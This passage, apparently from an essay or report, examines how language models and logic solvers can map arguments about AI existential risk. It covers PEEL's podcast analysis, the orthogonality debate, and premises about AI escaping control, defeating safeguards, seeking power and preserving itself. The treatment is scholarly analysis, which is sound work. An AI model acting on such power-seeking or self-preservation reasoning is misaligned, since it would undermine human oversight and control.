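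Meyer's main reply is that the alternative is usually no formal map, since people rarely take the time to make one. This is true of most papers, but less so of Carlsmith's, which already came with numbered premises and credences. Meyer adds that a person can check the structure before the numbers go in. This check is valuable, but a reviewer has to read the source closely to notice that a condition such as "without solved alignment" is missing, and that reading is much of the work of mapping. The third reply is that failures often expose real ambiguity in the text. Some do, but a failed extraction looks the same whether the sentence was ambiguous or the model misread it, and Meyer's own example is a sentence that human readers understand easily. The final chapter, *Conclusion*, recommends human review whenever much depends on the result.

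### PEEL and its grammar of premises

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, use language models for a different purpose. They want to know where opposed arguments part ways, and they do not judge which side is right. They first released the paper in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. Their method, PEEL (Premise Extraction using an Ensemble of LLMs), attaches no probabilities. Instead it gives every premise one of five types:

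| Type | What the premise states | Example from the podcast, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or was the case | Perpetual motion machines are impossible |
| Forecast | Something will happen | Superintelligence will arrive gradually |
| Causal | One thing produces or prevents another | A personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages |
| Definitional | What a term means or covers | Permanent control of a superintelligence amounts to a "perpetual safety machine" |
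| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | Contact with real people is preferable |

Three operators connect the premises. A plus sign joins premises that are used together, an arrow (⇒) points from premises to what they support, and a caret (^) attaches a value judgement to a claim. The premise types are useful because they suggest what might settle a dispute. Later evidence can settle a disagreement about a forecast, but it may not help people who define "relationship" differently.

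Koçak and colleagues used almost every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The episodes are long interviews, many of them with AI researchers and executives. At each stage, two "worker" models, DeepSeek and Claude, do the same task independently. A third model, GPT-4.1, acts as integrator. It compares both outputs with the source material and writes the final version, which may match both workers, one of them or neither.

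The models first summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. They then extract the guest's conclusions from the summary, along with the chain of premises behind each one. A second prompt asks the models to correct their own output, and an ordinary program sends back anything that breaks the grammar's rules. The arguments for 76.0% of the conclusions include at least one implicit premise, which the models supplied by assuming that the speaker meant to be coherent. Speakers stated more than 90% of their facts and forecasts explicitly, but left 42.5% of their evaluations implicit.

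The models then pair optimistic with pessimistic conclusions on the same topic and put each pair through three tests:

1. Could one person hold both conclusions? If so, the pair is not a disagreement.
2. Which claims in the two chains cannot both be true? Each such clash is a divergence.
3. Would a divergence disappear if the speakers settled another one? If so, it is derivative. If not, it is a root.

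### LeCun and Yampolskiy compared

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy appeared separately on the podcast. In PEEL's extraction, LeCun concludes that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI and can manage them through gradual development and countermeasures. He expects superintelligence to come in steps, starting with systems about as smart as a cat, so developers can add guardrails at each step. He also expects many groups to build AI, so good systems can fight rogue ones. He points out that engineers made turbojets safe by refining them for decades, without starting from a general theory of safety.

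Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, any more than they can build a perpetual motion machine. A guarantee would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more. The models added the implicit premise that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. Yampolskiy also says that existential risks, unlike breaches of computer security, allow no second chance.

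PEEL found seven divergences between the two chains, three of them roots:

- **Forecast:** LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving, eventually modify themselves, and interact with malicious people.
- **Causal:** LeCun thinks that good AI systems can defeat rogue ones. Yampolskiy thinks that there is no second chance.
- **Factual:** LeCun says that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Yampolskiy again replies that there is no second chance.

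The other four divergences follow from the forecast. They concern whether step-by-step guardrails are enough, whether anyone can guarantee that a system will obey, whether better systems are safer, and whether the turbojet or the perpetual motion machine is the right comparison. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the dispute comes down to three questions that researchers could investigate.

This improves on listening to two long interviews, after which many people would mainly remember the turbojet and perpetual motion machine analogies. But the details are not entirely right. The two forecasts are compatible, since superintelligence could arrive gradually and then keep modifying itself. PEEL's summary of the divergence makes them conflict only by adding that LeCun's path is manageable and Yampolskiy's is not, which is what the two men disagree about. Four of the seven divergences depend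 on this root one.

The causal and factual roots both rest on Yampolskiy's claim that there is no second chance. If the two men came to agree that people could recover from a serious failure, both roots might disappear, so they may not be independent. The claim is also much of the reason the conclusions conflict. Airlines manage the risk of crashes without guaranteeing that none will happen, and one could argue that AI risk can be managed the same way, unless people could not recover from the first serious failure. So the main crux may be whether people could recover from a failure, although PEEL's output suggests it is how gradually AI improves.

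Koçak and colleagues also observe that both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, and that their values therefore don't clash. This is surely right, but neither extracted chain contains an evaluative premise, so the observation came from the researchers rather than the extraction.

### The existential risk debate as a whole

The podcast yielded 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and removed 40 pairs in which both came from the same person. Of the remaining 9,182 pairs, 82.0% conflicted. The figure was 36.9% in the debate about jobs and 25.7% in the debate about AI and human relationships. In those two debates, people who sound opposed are often talking about different things. For example, one may be discussing whether AI can relieve loneliness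 and the other whether human company is better.

The next table groups the root disagreements about existential risk by the type of premise disputed. The base rate is each type's share of all the premises in the two chains, which is the share of disagreements one would expect if people disputed every type equally often.

| Type | Share of root disagreements | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
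| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The thousands of pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so Koçak and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling conclusions instead of pairs. All four differences from the base rate remained clear.

Koçak and colleagues infer that the two sides disagree mainly about how AI will develop and what effects it will have, and less about present facts or values. One objection is that speakers leave their values unstated, so a text-based method would miss a clash of values. Koçak and colleagues reply that PEEL recovers unstated evaluations, and that an earlier project, in which experts with opposed views worked together for months, reached a similar conclusion. In their comparison of Eugenia Kuyda and Andrew Huberman on AI companions, the root disagreements were all about values, including whether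 contact with an AI can be worth as much as contact with a person. So the method can find a clash of values, at least when the speakers come close to stating it.

The finding about facts is less secure. PEEL records a factual divergence only when both speakers make incompatible claims about the same matter. LeCun says that language models give no meaningful extra help with designing biological weapons. Yampolskiy's chain doesn't mention biological weapons, so PEEL records no divergence there, even if he believes the opposite. A low share of factual divergences may therefore mean that the two sides cite different facts, not that they agree on them. PEEL also uses "factual" broadly, for any claim of the form "X is the case" that the speaker doesn't argue for. This includes Yampolskiy's "no second chance", which can't simply be looked up.

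Disagreements about what counts as good evidence are common, but they don't fit the grammar. The investor Marc Andreessen, another optimist in the corpus, complains that arguments for existential risk make no testable predictions. He is objecting to the grounds for believing in the risk, not directly to a forecast or a cause. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their grammar does not separate such disagreements from disagreements about the world.

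As a step from pairwise comparisons towards a map of the debate, the models grouped the chains on each side by the causal mechanism they relied on. Among the pessimists, 14 chains from 12 speakers relied on a misaligned superintelligence whose goals leave no place for humans. Among the optimists, 10 chains from 10 speakers relied on there being no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. The researchers then matched the two lists by hand, under questions they chose themselves, so people still fitted the two sides' arguments together, as they had in MTAIR.

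### Speech, summaries and models as judges

Podcast guests talk to a host rather than to each other. Koçak and colleagues point out that if LeCun and Yampolskiy had met, one of them might have made a concession or explained a term, and some divergences would have vanished while others appeared. The summaries also leave out Fridman's side of the conversation, so a guest who doesn't repeat a premise Fridman has just stated may seem to have left it implicit. Guests also speak loosely, and a passing remark can become a numbered premise with the same standing as a claim the guest has defended in print.

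The pairing also doesn't account for interview dates, so a forecast from 2018 can be paired with one from 2026. A guest who saw no near-term path to superintelligence in 2018 and a guest who saw one in 2026 may disagree partly because they had seen different AI systems. This could explain some of the high share of forecast disagreements, and comparing only interviews from within a year or two of each other would show how much.

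The models extract arguments from the summaries, not the transcripts. The integrator has the transcript when it writes the final summary, but the models can't recover anything it omits or simplifies. Two doctoral students compared the extracted chains with thirty summaries and accepted nearly all the chains. This is good evidence that the chains match the summaries, but little evidence that the summaries match what the guests said. Different versions of the system also divide arguments more or less finely. PEEL extracted 109 chains from the thirty summaries in November 2025 and 200 from the same summaries in June 2026.

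After extraction, language models make nearly all the judgements: whether two conclusions conflict, where the chains diverge, what type each divergence is and which divergences are roots. The percentages in the table above depend on these judgements, but the students checked only the extraction. Koçak and colleagues read samples from every stage while developing the prompts, but only cases where the two workers disagreed. If both workers made the same mistake, such as treating two compatible forecasts as a contradiction, these samples would not have included it.

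## Which errors a logical check catches

A solver can run two checks on an argument. The validity check, described earlier, tests whether the premises could all be true while the conclusion is false. The consistency check leaves out the conclusion and tests whether the premises could all be true together. An argument passes both checks if its premises are compatible with each other but not with the denial of the conclusion.

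### Countermodels and contradictions

If an argument is invalid, a solver can often show why by producing a countermodel, a small imaginary world in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026), a set of logic problems for testing language models, gives the example of an invalid argument that every F is a G and *a* is a G, so *a* is an F. The countermodel contains two objects. Both are G, only the first is F, and *a* is the second.

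The same mistake is easier to make when the letters stand for something. Suppose every deceptive AI system passes its safety tests, and a particular system has passed its tests. It does not follow that this system is deceptive. In the countermodel, a deceptive system and an honest system both pass, and the system in question is the honest one.

A countermodel is useful because anyone can check it by hand, whereas readers have to take a verdict of "invalid" on trust. Language models can judge validity well without being able to build countermodels. Rabern and colleagues found that GPT-4o picked out the conclusions that followed in 86.3% of problems but built a working countermodel in only 10.0%. The reasoning model o3 scored almost 99% on both tasks. The solver Z3 checked every countermodel, so a plausible but wrong one received no credit.

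The consistency check is necessary because contradictory premises prove anything. An argument is valid if its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false, so an argument whose premises can't all be true is valid whatever its conclusion. For example, "the system is contained" implies "the system is contained or Paris is in Peru", because an "or" sentence needs only one true part. Adding the premise "the system is not contained" rules out the first part, so Paris must be in Peru. The same two premises also prove that Paris is not in Peru, and a validity check passes both arguments.

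Few authors contradict themselves that openly. More often the conflict is spread over several claims:

- The company deploys only systems that its evaluators fully understand.
- Nobody fully understands any system more capable than a human.
- The company has deployed a system more capable than a human.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. A reader who encounters them fifty pages apart may accept each one. A solver given all three finds the conflict immediately, though it can't determine which claim the author should give up.

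### From "every" to "some", and from "possible" to "likely"

Suppose a writer argues that every safeguard is defeated by some AI system, and concludes that some AI system defeats every safeguard. In English the two sentences look like rearrangements of each other. In first-order logic the difference is visible in the order of "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃):

```
Premise:     ∀x (Safeguard(x) → ∃y (System(y) ∧ Defeats(y, x)))
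Conclusion:  ∃y (System(y) ∧ ∀x (Safeguard(x) → Defeats(y, x)))
```

The premise allows a different system for each safeguard. The conclusion requires one system that defeats them all. Two safeguards and two systems are enough for a countermodel:

| | Defeats the monitor | Defeats the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| System A | Yes | No |
| System B | No | Yes |

Each safeguard fails against one of the two systems, A and B, but neither system defeats both safeguards. This matters in practice because a developer who applied both safeguards to every system would stop both A and B.

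The writer might reply that AI systems share what they learn, so whatever one can defeat, all can defeat. Adding this as a premise nearly repairs the argument, but the solver still returns a countermodel, a world with no safeguards and no systems, where the premises are true because they have nothing to apply to. The argument becomes valid once the writer also adds that at least one safeguard exists, a technicality that nobody would dispute. The premise about shared learning is a substantial claim about how AI systems behave, and the original argument depended on it as an unstated assumption.

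Inferring "likely" from "possible" is a simpler error. An event with a probability of 1% is possible but unlikely, so "possible" does not imply "likely". If a translator writes the two claims about a hypothesis *h* as Possible(*h*) and Likely(*h*), a solver will reject the step from the first to the second.

Hardly anyone moves from "possible" to "likely" in a single sentence. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people in the AI risk debate do it gradually. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and goals can vary independently, as a claim about what is possible in principle. The post accepts that his arguments undermine the idea that AI is guaranteed to behave morally, but objects that people then treat the thesis as if it showed a high chance of hostile AI. A solver could catch this error only if the translator kept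 the two claims separate. If the translator wrote Dangerous(x) for both, the error would not appear in the formal version.

### Two kinds of intelligence

Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses within an argument. Rivers have banks, and banks lend money, but rivers don't have anything that lends money. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for existential risk makes the same mistake with the word "intelligence". In paraphrase, they reconstruct the case as follows:

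1. People may realistically build superintelligent AI, and it would escape human control. (They call this the singularity claim.)
2. Intelligence of any level is compatible with any goals. (This is the orthogonality thesis.)
3. So superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but they take the first to be about general intelligence (the human kind, but much more of it) and the second to be about instrumental intelligence (skill at finding the means to whatever goals one already has).

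They then try a single sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone raised to care only about counting grains of sand could come to see that there are better things to do, so a system that far surpasses people in nearly every domain should be able to do the same.

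If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. AlphaZero plays chess and Go at a superhuman level but threatens nobody, because it has no concept of anything beyond the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous once it works out that it would win more games if it had more computing power and nobody could switch it off. Müller and Cannon reply that a machine that can reason beyond the board in this way has more than instrumental intelligence. If it can consider the electricity supply, they see no reason why it couldn't also consider whether winning at chess is worth the consequences.

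### One argument, three verdicts

To test the charge of invalidity, someone has to choose predicates. Let the variable x range over the AI systems that people may realistically build, and let AnyGoal(x) mean that x's intelligence is compatible with any goal. A translator who hears only one sense of "intelligence" will use one predicate for superintelligence:

```
∃x Super(x)
∀x (Super(x) → Uncontrolled(x))
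∀x (Super(x) → AnyGoal(x))
∀x ((Uncontrolled(x) ∧ AnyGoal(x)) → Risk(x))
Therefore: ∃x Risk(x)
```

The first two lines make up the singularity claim, and the third applies the orthogonality thesis to superintelligence. The fourth is an addition that makes the argument valid by connecting control and goals to risk, which none of the original premises does.

A translator who agrees with Müller and Cannon will use two predicates, replacing Super with General in the first two lines and with Instrumental in the third. This makes the argument invalid. The countermodel contains one system, which has general superintelligence and is out of control but lacks instrumental superintelligence, so the third line doesn't apply to it.

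That would be a strange system, better than people at nearly everything except achieving goals. A bridging premise excludes it:

```
∀x (General(x) → Instrumental(x))
```

With this premise the argument is valid again, and Müller and Cannon themselves call it plausible that general intelligence includes the instrumental kind. Their answer is that the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part of a general intelligence. One way to write this is to restrict the third line to systems that have instrumental intelligence and nothing more:

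```
∀x ((Instrumental(x) ∧ ¬General(x)) → AnyGoal(x))
```

The bridging premise no longer helps, and this time the countermodel is plausible. It contains a superintelligence that nobody controls but that can't have just any goal, because it thinks about its goals. To rule this out, a defender of the argument would have to add the premise that general superintelligence is compatible with any goal, which Müller and Cannon reject.

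The solver is correct in every case, but whether the argument comes out valid depends on how the translator reads the orthogonality thesis. A translator who takes the thesis to cover all intelligence will get a valid argument with a disputed premise, while one who takes it to cover only instrumental intelligence will get an invalid argument with true premises. Under both readings, the dispute is about whether a superintelligence capable of reflection could keep a destructive goal.

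### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström defends the version with one predicate. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021), he argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because he can't find any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal.

His example is a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He grants that it could reflect on this goal, since superintelligence by definition includes everything people can do. Suppose it considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. While it deliberates, it still judges "better" by the number of paperclips. Switching goals would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch.

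Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the paperclip maker and its paperclips, but offer to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip maker changed its goal to preserving ecosystems. The paperclip maker would then agree, because agreeing would leave more paperclips than refusing.

Müller and Cannon had also listed thoughts that a superintelligent Go player supposedly could and couldn't have. It could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not that killing all humans has negative utility. They found this distinction arbitrary. Häggström replies that "not accessible" may mean either that the system can't consider a claim or that it can't conclude that the claim is true. The Go player can consider whether killing everyone has negative utility, but it concludes that the answer is no, because for a system that cares only about Go, negative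 utility means fewer wins. He says that greater intelligence should make false claims harder to accept, and that the claim that killing everyone has negative utility is false by the system's own standard.

The reply works only if words such as "better" and "utility" refer to the system's own goals. Häggström recognises this and considers the alternative, moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants. Moral realism would rescue Müller and Cannon's position only if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover the moral truth and would then act on it. Häggström calls the combination of these three claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't claim to refute it. He adds that even if it holds, people may not be safe, since the true morality might favour replacing them with something that experiences more pleasure.

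Häggström's reply largely answers the charge of equivocation. A system good at achieving goals in a wide range of environments could plan around the people who might switch it off, so "intelligence" can have the same meaning in both premises. He does less to show that the orthogonality thesis is true of such a system. Müller and Cannon's evidence against it is that people revise their goals. Häggström suggests that people do so partly because they are confused about their goals, which a superintelligence might not be. Neither side offers evidence from an actual AI system.

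The two sides may also understand "risk" differently. Häggström counts any probability above zero as a risk, which makes the added fourth line easy to accept but the conclusion weak. He estimates existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at roughly 10%, but he bases that figure on a separate book, not on these two premises. Reading Risk(x) as "x is likely to destroy humanity" gives a much stronger conclusion, but the fourth line then contains the jump from "possible" to "likely". A solver would still pass the argument because that jump is now a premise.

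### Is the feared AI both brilliant and stupid?

On Lex Fridman's podcast, Marc Andreessen claimed that arguments for existential risk contradict themselves. The language models used by Koçak and colleagues paraphrased him as saying that these arguments assume AI is capable enough to destroy the world, yet so limited that bugs in its code or blind obedience to rules would send it off course. If he is right, the arguments are unsound, because contradictory premises can't all be true.

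A consistency check on Capable(*a*) and Foolish(*a*) finds no contradiction. The solver returns a world with one system that is both. To get a contradiction, one has to add a premise:

```
∀x (Capable(x) → ¬Foolish(x))
```

Whether the premise is plausible depends on what "foolish" means. If it means misunderstanding what the designers wanted, the premise looks reasonable, because a system that can outwit all of humanity would probably understand its designers. But the paperclip example doesn't require a misunderstanding. The AI may know, without caring, that its designers would be horrified. If "foolish" means pursuing a goal that people find pointless, the added premise contradicts the orthogonality thesis. So the charge of contradiction succeeds only if the arguments require the AI to misunderstand its designers, or if great capability rules out pursuing a goal that people find pointless.

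Müller and Cannon point to an older version of the puzzle, which Roman Yampolskiy called the "singularity paradox", in which people fear that superintelligent machines will be too dumb to have common sense. Yampolskiy is a pessimist about AI, so someone can notice the tension without accepting Andreessen's conclusion.

Koçak and colleagues' system paired Andreessen's charge with AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that an AI able to find security flaws could reach the internet on its own. The system summarised this as a coherent account of escape that implies there is no contradiction. A coherent story can answer a charge of contradiction, as the solver's one-system world does, but this one covers only the AI's capability and doesn't mention foolishness, so it leaves Andreessen's charge unanswered.

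### A contradiction that readers had missed

An automated prover has found a contradiction in a famous philosophical argument. In a manuscript, the logician Kurt Gödel argued for the existence of God from axioms about "positive" properties. The argument had been popular since the early 1970s, but Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2016) that nobody noticed the axioms were inconsistent until the prover Leo-II detected it in 2013. Leo-II works in higher-order logic, which can generalise about properties as well as objects.

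The fault is in Gödel's definition of an essence. He defined an essence of a thing as a property that entails all of the thing's properties, but he didn't require the thing to have that essence. Nothing can have the property of being different from itself, so that property entails every property, for the same reason that contradictory premises prove anything. It therefore counts as an essence of everything. Gödel also defined necessary existence so that a thing exists necessarily only if, for each of its essences, something must have that essence. Nothing could then exist necessarily, because something would have to be different from itself. This contradicts his axioms, which imply that something could exist necessarily.

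The logician Dana Scott's version of Gödel's ontological argument avoids the inconsistency because Scott slightly changed the notion of essence, Benzmüller explains in the mailing-list thread *Odifreddi* (2022). Automated tools later verified Scott's version, according to *Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* (2025), which Scott wrote with Benzmüller. In the *Odifreddi* thread, Timothy Chow called the inconsistency a ["minor, fixable bug"](S10).

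Chow has a point, since the repaired argument still works. But people had discussed the faulty axioms for about four decades, and Benzmüller knew of no earlier report that they were inconsistent.

A validity check alone would not have exposed the inconsistency in Gödel's original axioms, because God's existence does follow from them, as does God's non-existence. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo found the prover's refutation time-consuming to understand and had to reconstruct it in the proof assistant Isabelle.

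Arguments about AI usually start as prose, unlike Gödel's ontological argument, which he wrote in formulas. When a prover finds a contradiction in the formal version of an AI argument, someone therefore has to check whether the author or the translator introduced it.

### What passes both checks

An argument can be valid and consistent and still have a false premise. In an essay for the investment firm a16z, Andreessen says that AI has no goals and doesn't want anything because it isn't alive. This amounts to calling a premise of the risk argument false, and neither the validity check nor the consistency check can settle whether it is.

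A logical check also doesn't catch weak evidence, because the formula ∃x Super(x) is the same whether the translator bases it on a survey of experts, a trend in computing power or a guess.

Circular arguments also pass a logical check, since any claim follows from itself. Häggström acknowledges a mild case in one of his replies. When someone asked why the paperclip maker couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more, he answered that its goal would then never have been simply to make paperclips. His answer is logically valid but assumes that an AI can have a fixed final goal of that kind, which is part of what he was defending.

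| Error | Example | Does a logical check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion doesn't follow from the formulas | Each safeguard has a system that defeats it, so one system defeats them all | Yes |
| The formulas contradict each other | Gödel's original axioms | Yes, with a consistency check |
| Equivocation | "Intelligence" in Müller and Cannon's reconstruction | Only if the translator gives each sense its own predicate |
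| Sliding from "possible" to "likely" | AI could have any goal, so it will probably be hostile | Only if the translator keeps the two apart and doesn't add the slide as a premise |
| A contradiction hidden by wording | An AI that is both capable and foolish, if one excludes the other | Only if the translator writes down what the words exclude |
| Circular reasoning | Assuming fixed goals in order to defend them | No |
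| A false premise | "AI has no goals", if it does | No |
| Weak evidence | A guess entered as a premise | No |

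## Unstated premises

Several arguments in the previous section became valid only after someone added a premise, such as the claim that AI systems share what they learn. An implicit premise is a claim that an argument needs but its author did not state. Logicians call an argument with a missing part an enthymeme.

Almost every argument in prose leaves a premise unstated. Hitchcock (1985), in *Enthymematic Arguments*, observes that most arguments outside careful philosophy and mathematics are deductively invalid as stated. The omission is usually harmless. Someone who says "It is cold, so I should put on my coat" doesn't need to add that coats keep people warm.

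The same habit lets doubtful claims go unchallenged. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) describes a study of Italian campaign slogans from 2006. Voters mostly didn't challenge contestable claims that the slogans only implied, but objected at once when pilot versions stated the same claims openly. But an author who leaves out a premise isn't necessarily hiding it. Hitchcock once reasoned that a house would be easy to find because it was just off the main road, and he wasn't aware that he had left out a premise.

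### The connecting premise

Any argument becomes valid if we add the premise "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true". Jacquette's *Charity and the Reiteration Problem for Enthymemes* gives the example "Roses are red; therefore violets are blue", which becomes valid when we add "if roses are red, then violets are blue". In first-order logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its second part is true, so the argument also counts as sound.

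The same addition would complete "Computers beat people at chess, so AI will destroy humanity" and "Computers beat people at chess, so AI is harmless", and a solver would accept both as valid. Validity alone therefore doesn't show whether a reconstruction includes the premise the author relied on.

Hitchcock explains the problem with such additions using the argument "Two plus two equals four, so Ulan Bator is the capital of Outer Mongolia." The only way to show that the premise connecting these two claims is true is to show that Ulan Bator is the capital, and anyone who can do that doesn't need the argument.

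Jacquette points out that some arguments need connecting premises, so we can't ban them outright. Suppose a company has a rule that it postpones a launch if the model fails its safety test. An employee who says "The model failed, so the launch is postponed" has left out that rule.

### Rules for choosing an addition

*ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang et al., 2025) says a reconstructed argument should be valid and faithful to the original, two requirements it takes from the philosophers Georg Brun and Gregor Betz, among others. Faithfulness is the difficult requirement, since validity is easy to achieve. Writers on informal logic, the study of reasoning in ordinary language, have proposed several rules for choosing which unstated premises to add.

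The best-known principle for choosing unstated premises is charity, under which we choose the addition that makes the argument as strong as it can reasonably be. Jacquette defends charity partly by arguing that people who argue usually want to offer good arguments and are able to. He would allow connecting premises only when there are independent reasons to reject every other option.

Jacquette's main example is an argument from Dumas's novel *The Black Tulip*. Despising flowers offends God, the offence grows with the beauty of the flower, and the tulip is the most beautiful flower, so whoever despises the tulip offends God beyond measure. "Beyond measure" doesn't follow from these premises. We could add the premise that the most beautiful flower is beautiful beyond measure, but Jacquette finds that barely intelligible. He thinks it more charitable to weaken the conclusion to say that despising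 tulips offends God as much as despising any flower can.

Charity may conflict with accuracy, because someone who repairs a weak argument until it is strong may end up evaluating their own argument instead of the original. *A New Approach to Charity* finds little advice on what to do when the two conflict. In *Enthymemes*, Paglieri and Woods (2010) report that their earlier work gave more weight to parsimony and less to charity.

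Another rule is to add the weakest premise that suffices, so as to put as little as possible into the author's mouth. This sounds cautious, but taken literally it selects the connecting premise every time. Let P be the stated premises, C the conclusion and Q any addition that makes the argument valid. Then:

- P and Q together imply C.
- So Q by itself implies "if P, then C".

Every added premise that makes the argument valid therefore implies the connecting premise, so none can be weaker than it. The rule can be useful only if combined with another that excludes trivial additions.

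We might instead look for a premise the author would accept. This keeps opponents from inventing assumptions for the author. But Jacquette objects that we usually can't find out what an author had in mind, and Hitchcock's house example suggests that the author may not have had any premise in mind. Even an author we can ask may be constructing the premise for the first time. The rule is still useful in one case, when the author rejects every premise that would complete the argument, because the argument then has a serious problem.

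A further rule is that people should be able to assess the added premise without first deciding whether the conclusion is true. Hitchcock generalises the connecting premise over whatever the stated premise and the conclusion both mention, as far as is plausible. Suppose someone says that Samantha is trustworthy because she has red hair. The connecting premise is "if Samantha has red hair, she is trustworthy", and the generalisation is "anyone with red hair is trustworthy", which we can test on other people. However, the generalisation is a much stronger claim than the speaker made, and the speaker may have been thinking only of the redheads in Samantha's family.

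Pastor and Oostdijk limit the choice of missing premise with argumentation schemes, the recurring patterns of everyday argument that the philosopher Douglas Walton and others catalogued. An annotator has to identify an argument's pattern before writing the missing premise. Suppose someone argues that AI may well cause human extinction because many AI researchers say so. The connecting premise would be "if many AI researchers say so, it is true". The scheme for expert opinion requires a more specific premise, that AI researchers are experts on this question. AI Impacts disputes that premise in its counterargument about forecasting skill. Even with a scheme, the annotator has to interpret what the author meant and can still end up with a straw man.

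### From "power is useful" to "AI will seek power"

Many arguments for AI risk move from a premise about what is useful to a conclusion about behaviour, such as from "power is useful for most goals" to "advanced AI systems will seek power". Swoboda and colleagues, summarising the case for AI risk, make the same move for self-preservation. They say it is useful for virtually any final goal, so an AI would likely prioritise its own continued operation.

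Hitchcock's method gives the generalisation "advanced AI systems will seek whatever is useful for most goals". We could test this on other useful things, such as knowledge or a reputation for honesty. But the generalisation doesn't explain why the systems would seek these things, and there are at least two possible explanations.

The planning version adds two premises:

1. Power is useful for most goals. (Stated)
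2. Whatever is useful for most goals will be useful for the goals of advanced AI systems. (Added)
3. Advanced AI systems will seek whatever is useful for their goals. (Added)

The training version adds two others:

1. Power is useful for most goals. (Stated)
2. Developers will train advanced AI systems on tasks with many different goals. (Added)
3. Training on many different goals makes a system seek whatever is useful for most goals. (Added)

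Both versions are valid, but they lead to different disputes. The planning version is open to Thorstad's reply that he wouldn't rob a bank, however useful the money. A defender then has to argue that advanced AI systems will lack the other goals, such as fairness, that keep Thorstad from robbing the bank. A critic could also dispute premise 2 by suggesting that developers will give the systems unusual goals for which power is of little use.

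The dispute over the training version is about what happens in training. A system learns from the tasks it receives, even though power may be useful for most goals in the wider world. If those tasks offer no chance to gain power, or if developers penalise every attempt, premise 3 looks doubtful. The planning version could hold even then, because a system that had never gained anything from power might still work out that power would help. Someone who denies that AI systems have goals of their own can reject the planning version but still has to answer the training version.

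The evidence relevant to each version also differs. For the planning version, researchers could study what a system does when gaining power would serve its goal but break a rule its developers taught it to follow. For the training version, they could compare systems that received different rewards for the same tasks.

The training version would be an unfaithful reconstruction of Carlsmith's argument, which is about systems that make plans in pursuit of objectives, even if a reader who finds that version more plausible might choose it out of charity.

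### The human frailty argument

Sceptical arguments have the same problem. One example is the complaint about human frailty that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct. They use "frailty" broadly, for limits of body, knowledge and character in individuals and organisations. Examples are carelessness about training data, complacency about what a system can do, and partisanship in writing regulations. In paraphrase, the argument is:

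1. AI poses an existential risk only if there is human frailty.
2. If 1 is true, people can reduce the existential risk by reducing the relevant frailty.
3. So people can reduce the existential risk by reducing the relevant frailty. (From 1 and 2)
4. People have other reasons to spend resources on reducing that frailty.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.
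6. So there is little need to devote significant resources to those scenarios. (From 3, 4 and 5)

Lines 2 and 5 are connecting premises. Line 2 has the form "if 1, then 3", and line 5 has the form "if 3 and 4, then 6". They make the argument valid, but they contain most of what a critic would want to question.

Line 2 also needs the premise that people can reduce the relevant frailty by enough to matter. Removing a necessary condition for something prevents it, but people can't always remove the condition in practice. Oxygen is necessary for house fires, for example, yet nobody prevents fires by removing the oxygen from houses. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people can reduce the frailty enough. They cite arguments that people can't adequately monitor artificial general intelligence, and they note that leading experts disagree so widely about the risk that some of them must be fundamentally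 wrong.

Line 5 could rest on either of two claims. The first is that reducing frailty would lower the risk so much that research on takeover would add little. The dispute is then about how much risk would remain. Swoboda and colleagues argue that people may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which frailties matter most, in which case the research would be part of the work of reducing frailty. They also point out that humanity may get only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligence.

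The other possible claim is that resources are scarce and do more good when spent on frailty. This claim is about costs and priorities, and someone could accept it while believing that a large risk of takeover would remain. Line 4 matters more for this claim, because the other benefits of reducing frailty are reasons to spend the money on it. Swoboda and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks pursuing both is too costly would have to show that it is.

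Defending line 1 can also weaken the rest of the argument. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who work separately and responsibly, but whose results become dangerous when combined. A defender can reply that failing to notice the danger is a frailty. But if every harm from technology counts as frailty, line 1 is trivially true, and the advice to reduce frailty just means avoiding whatever might cause a catastrophe.

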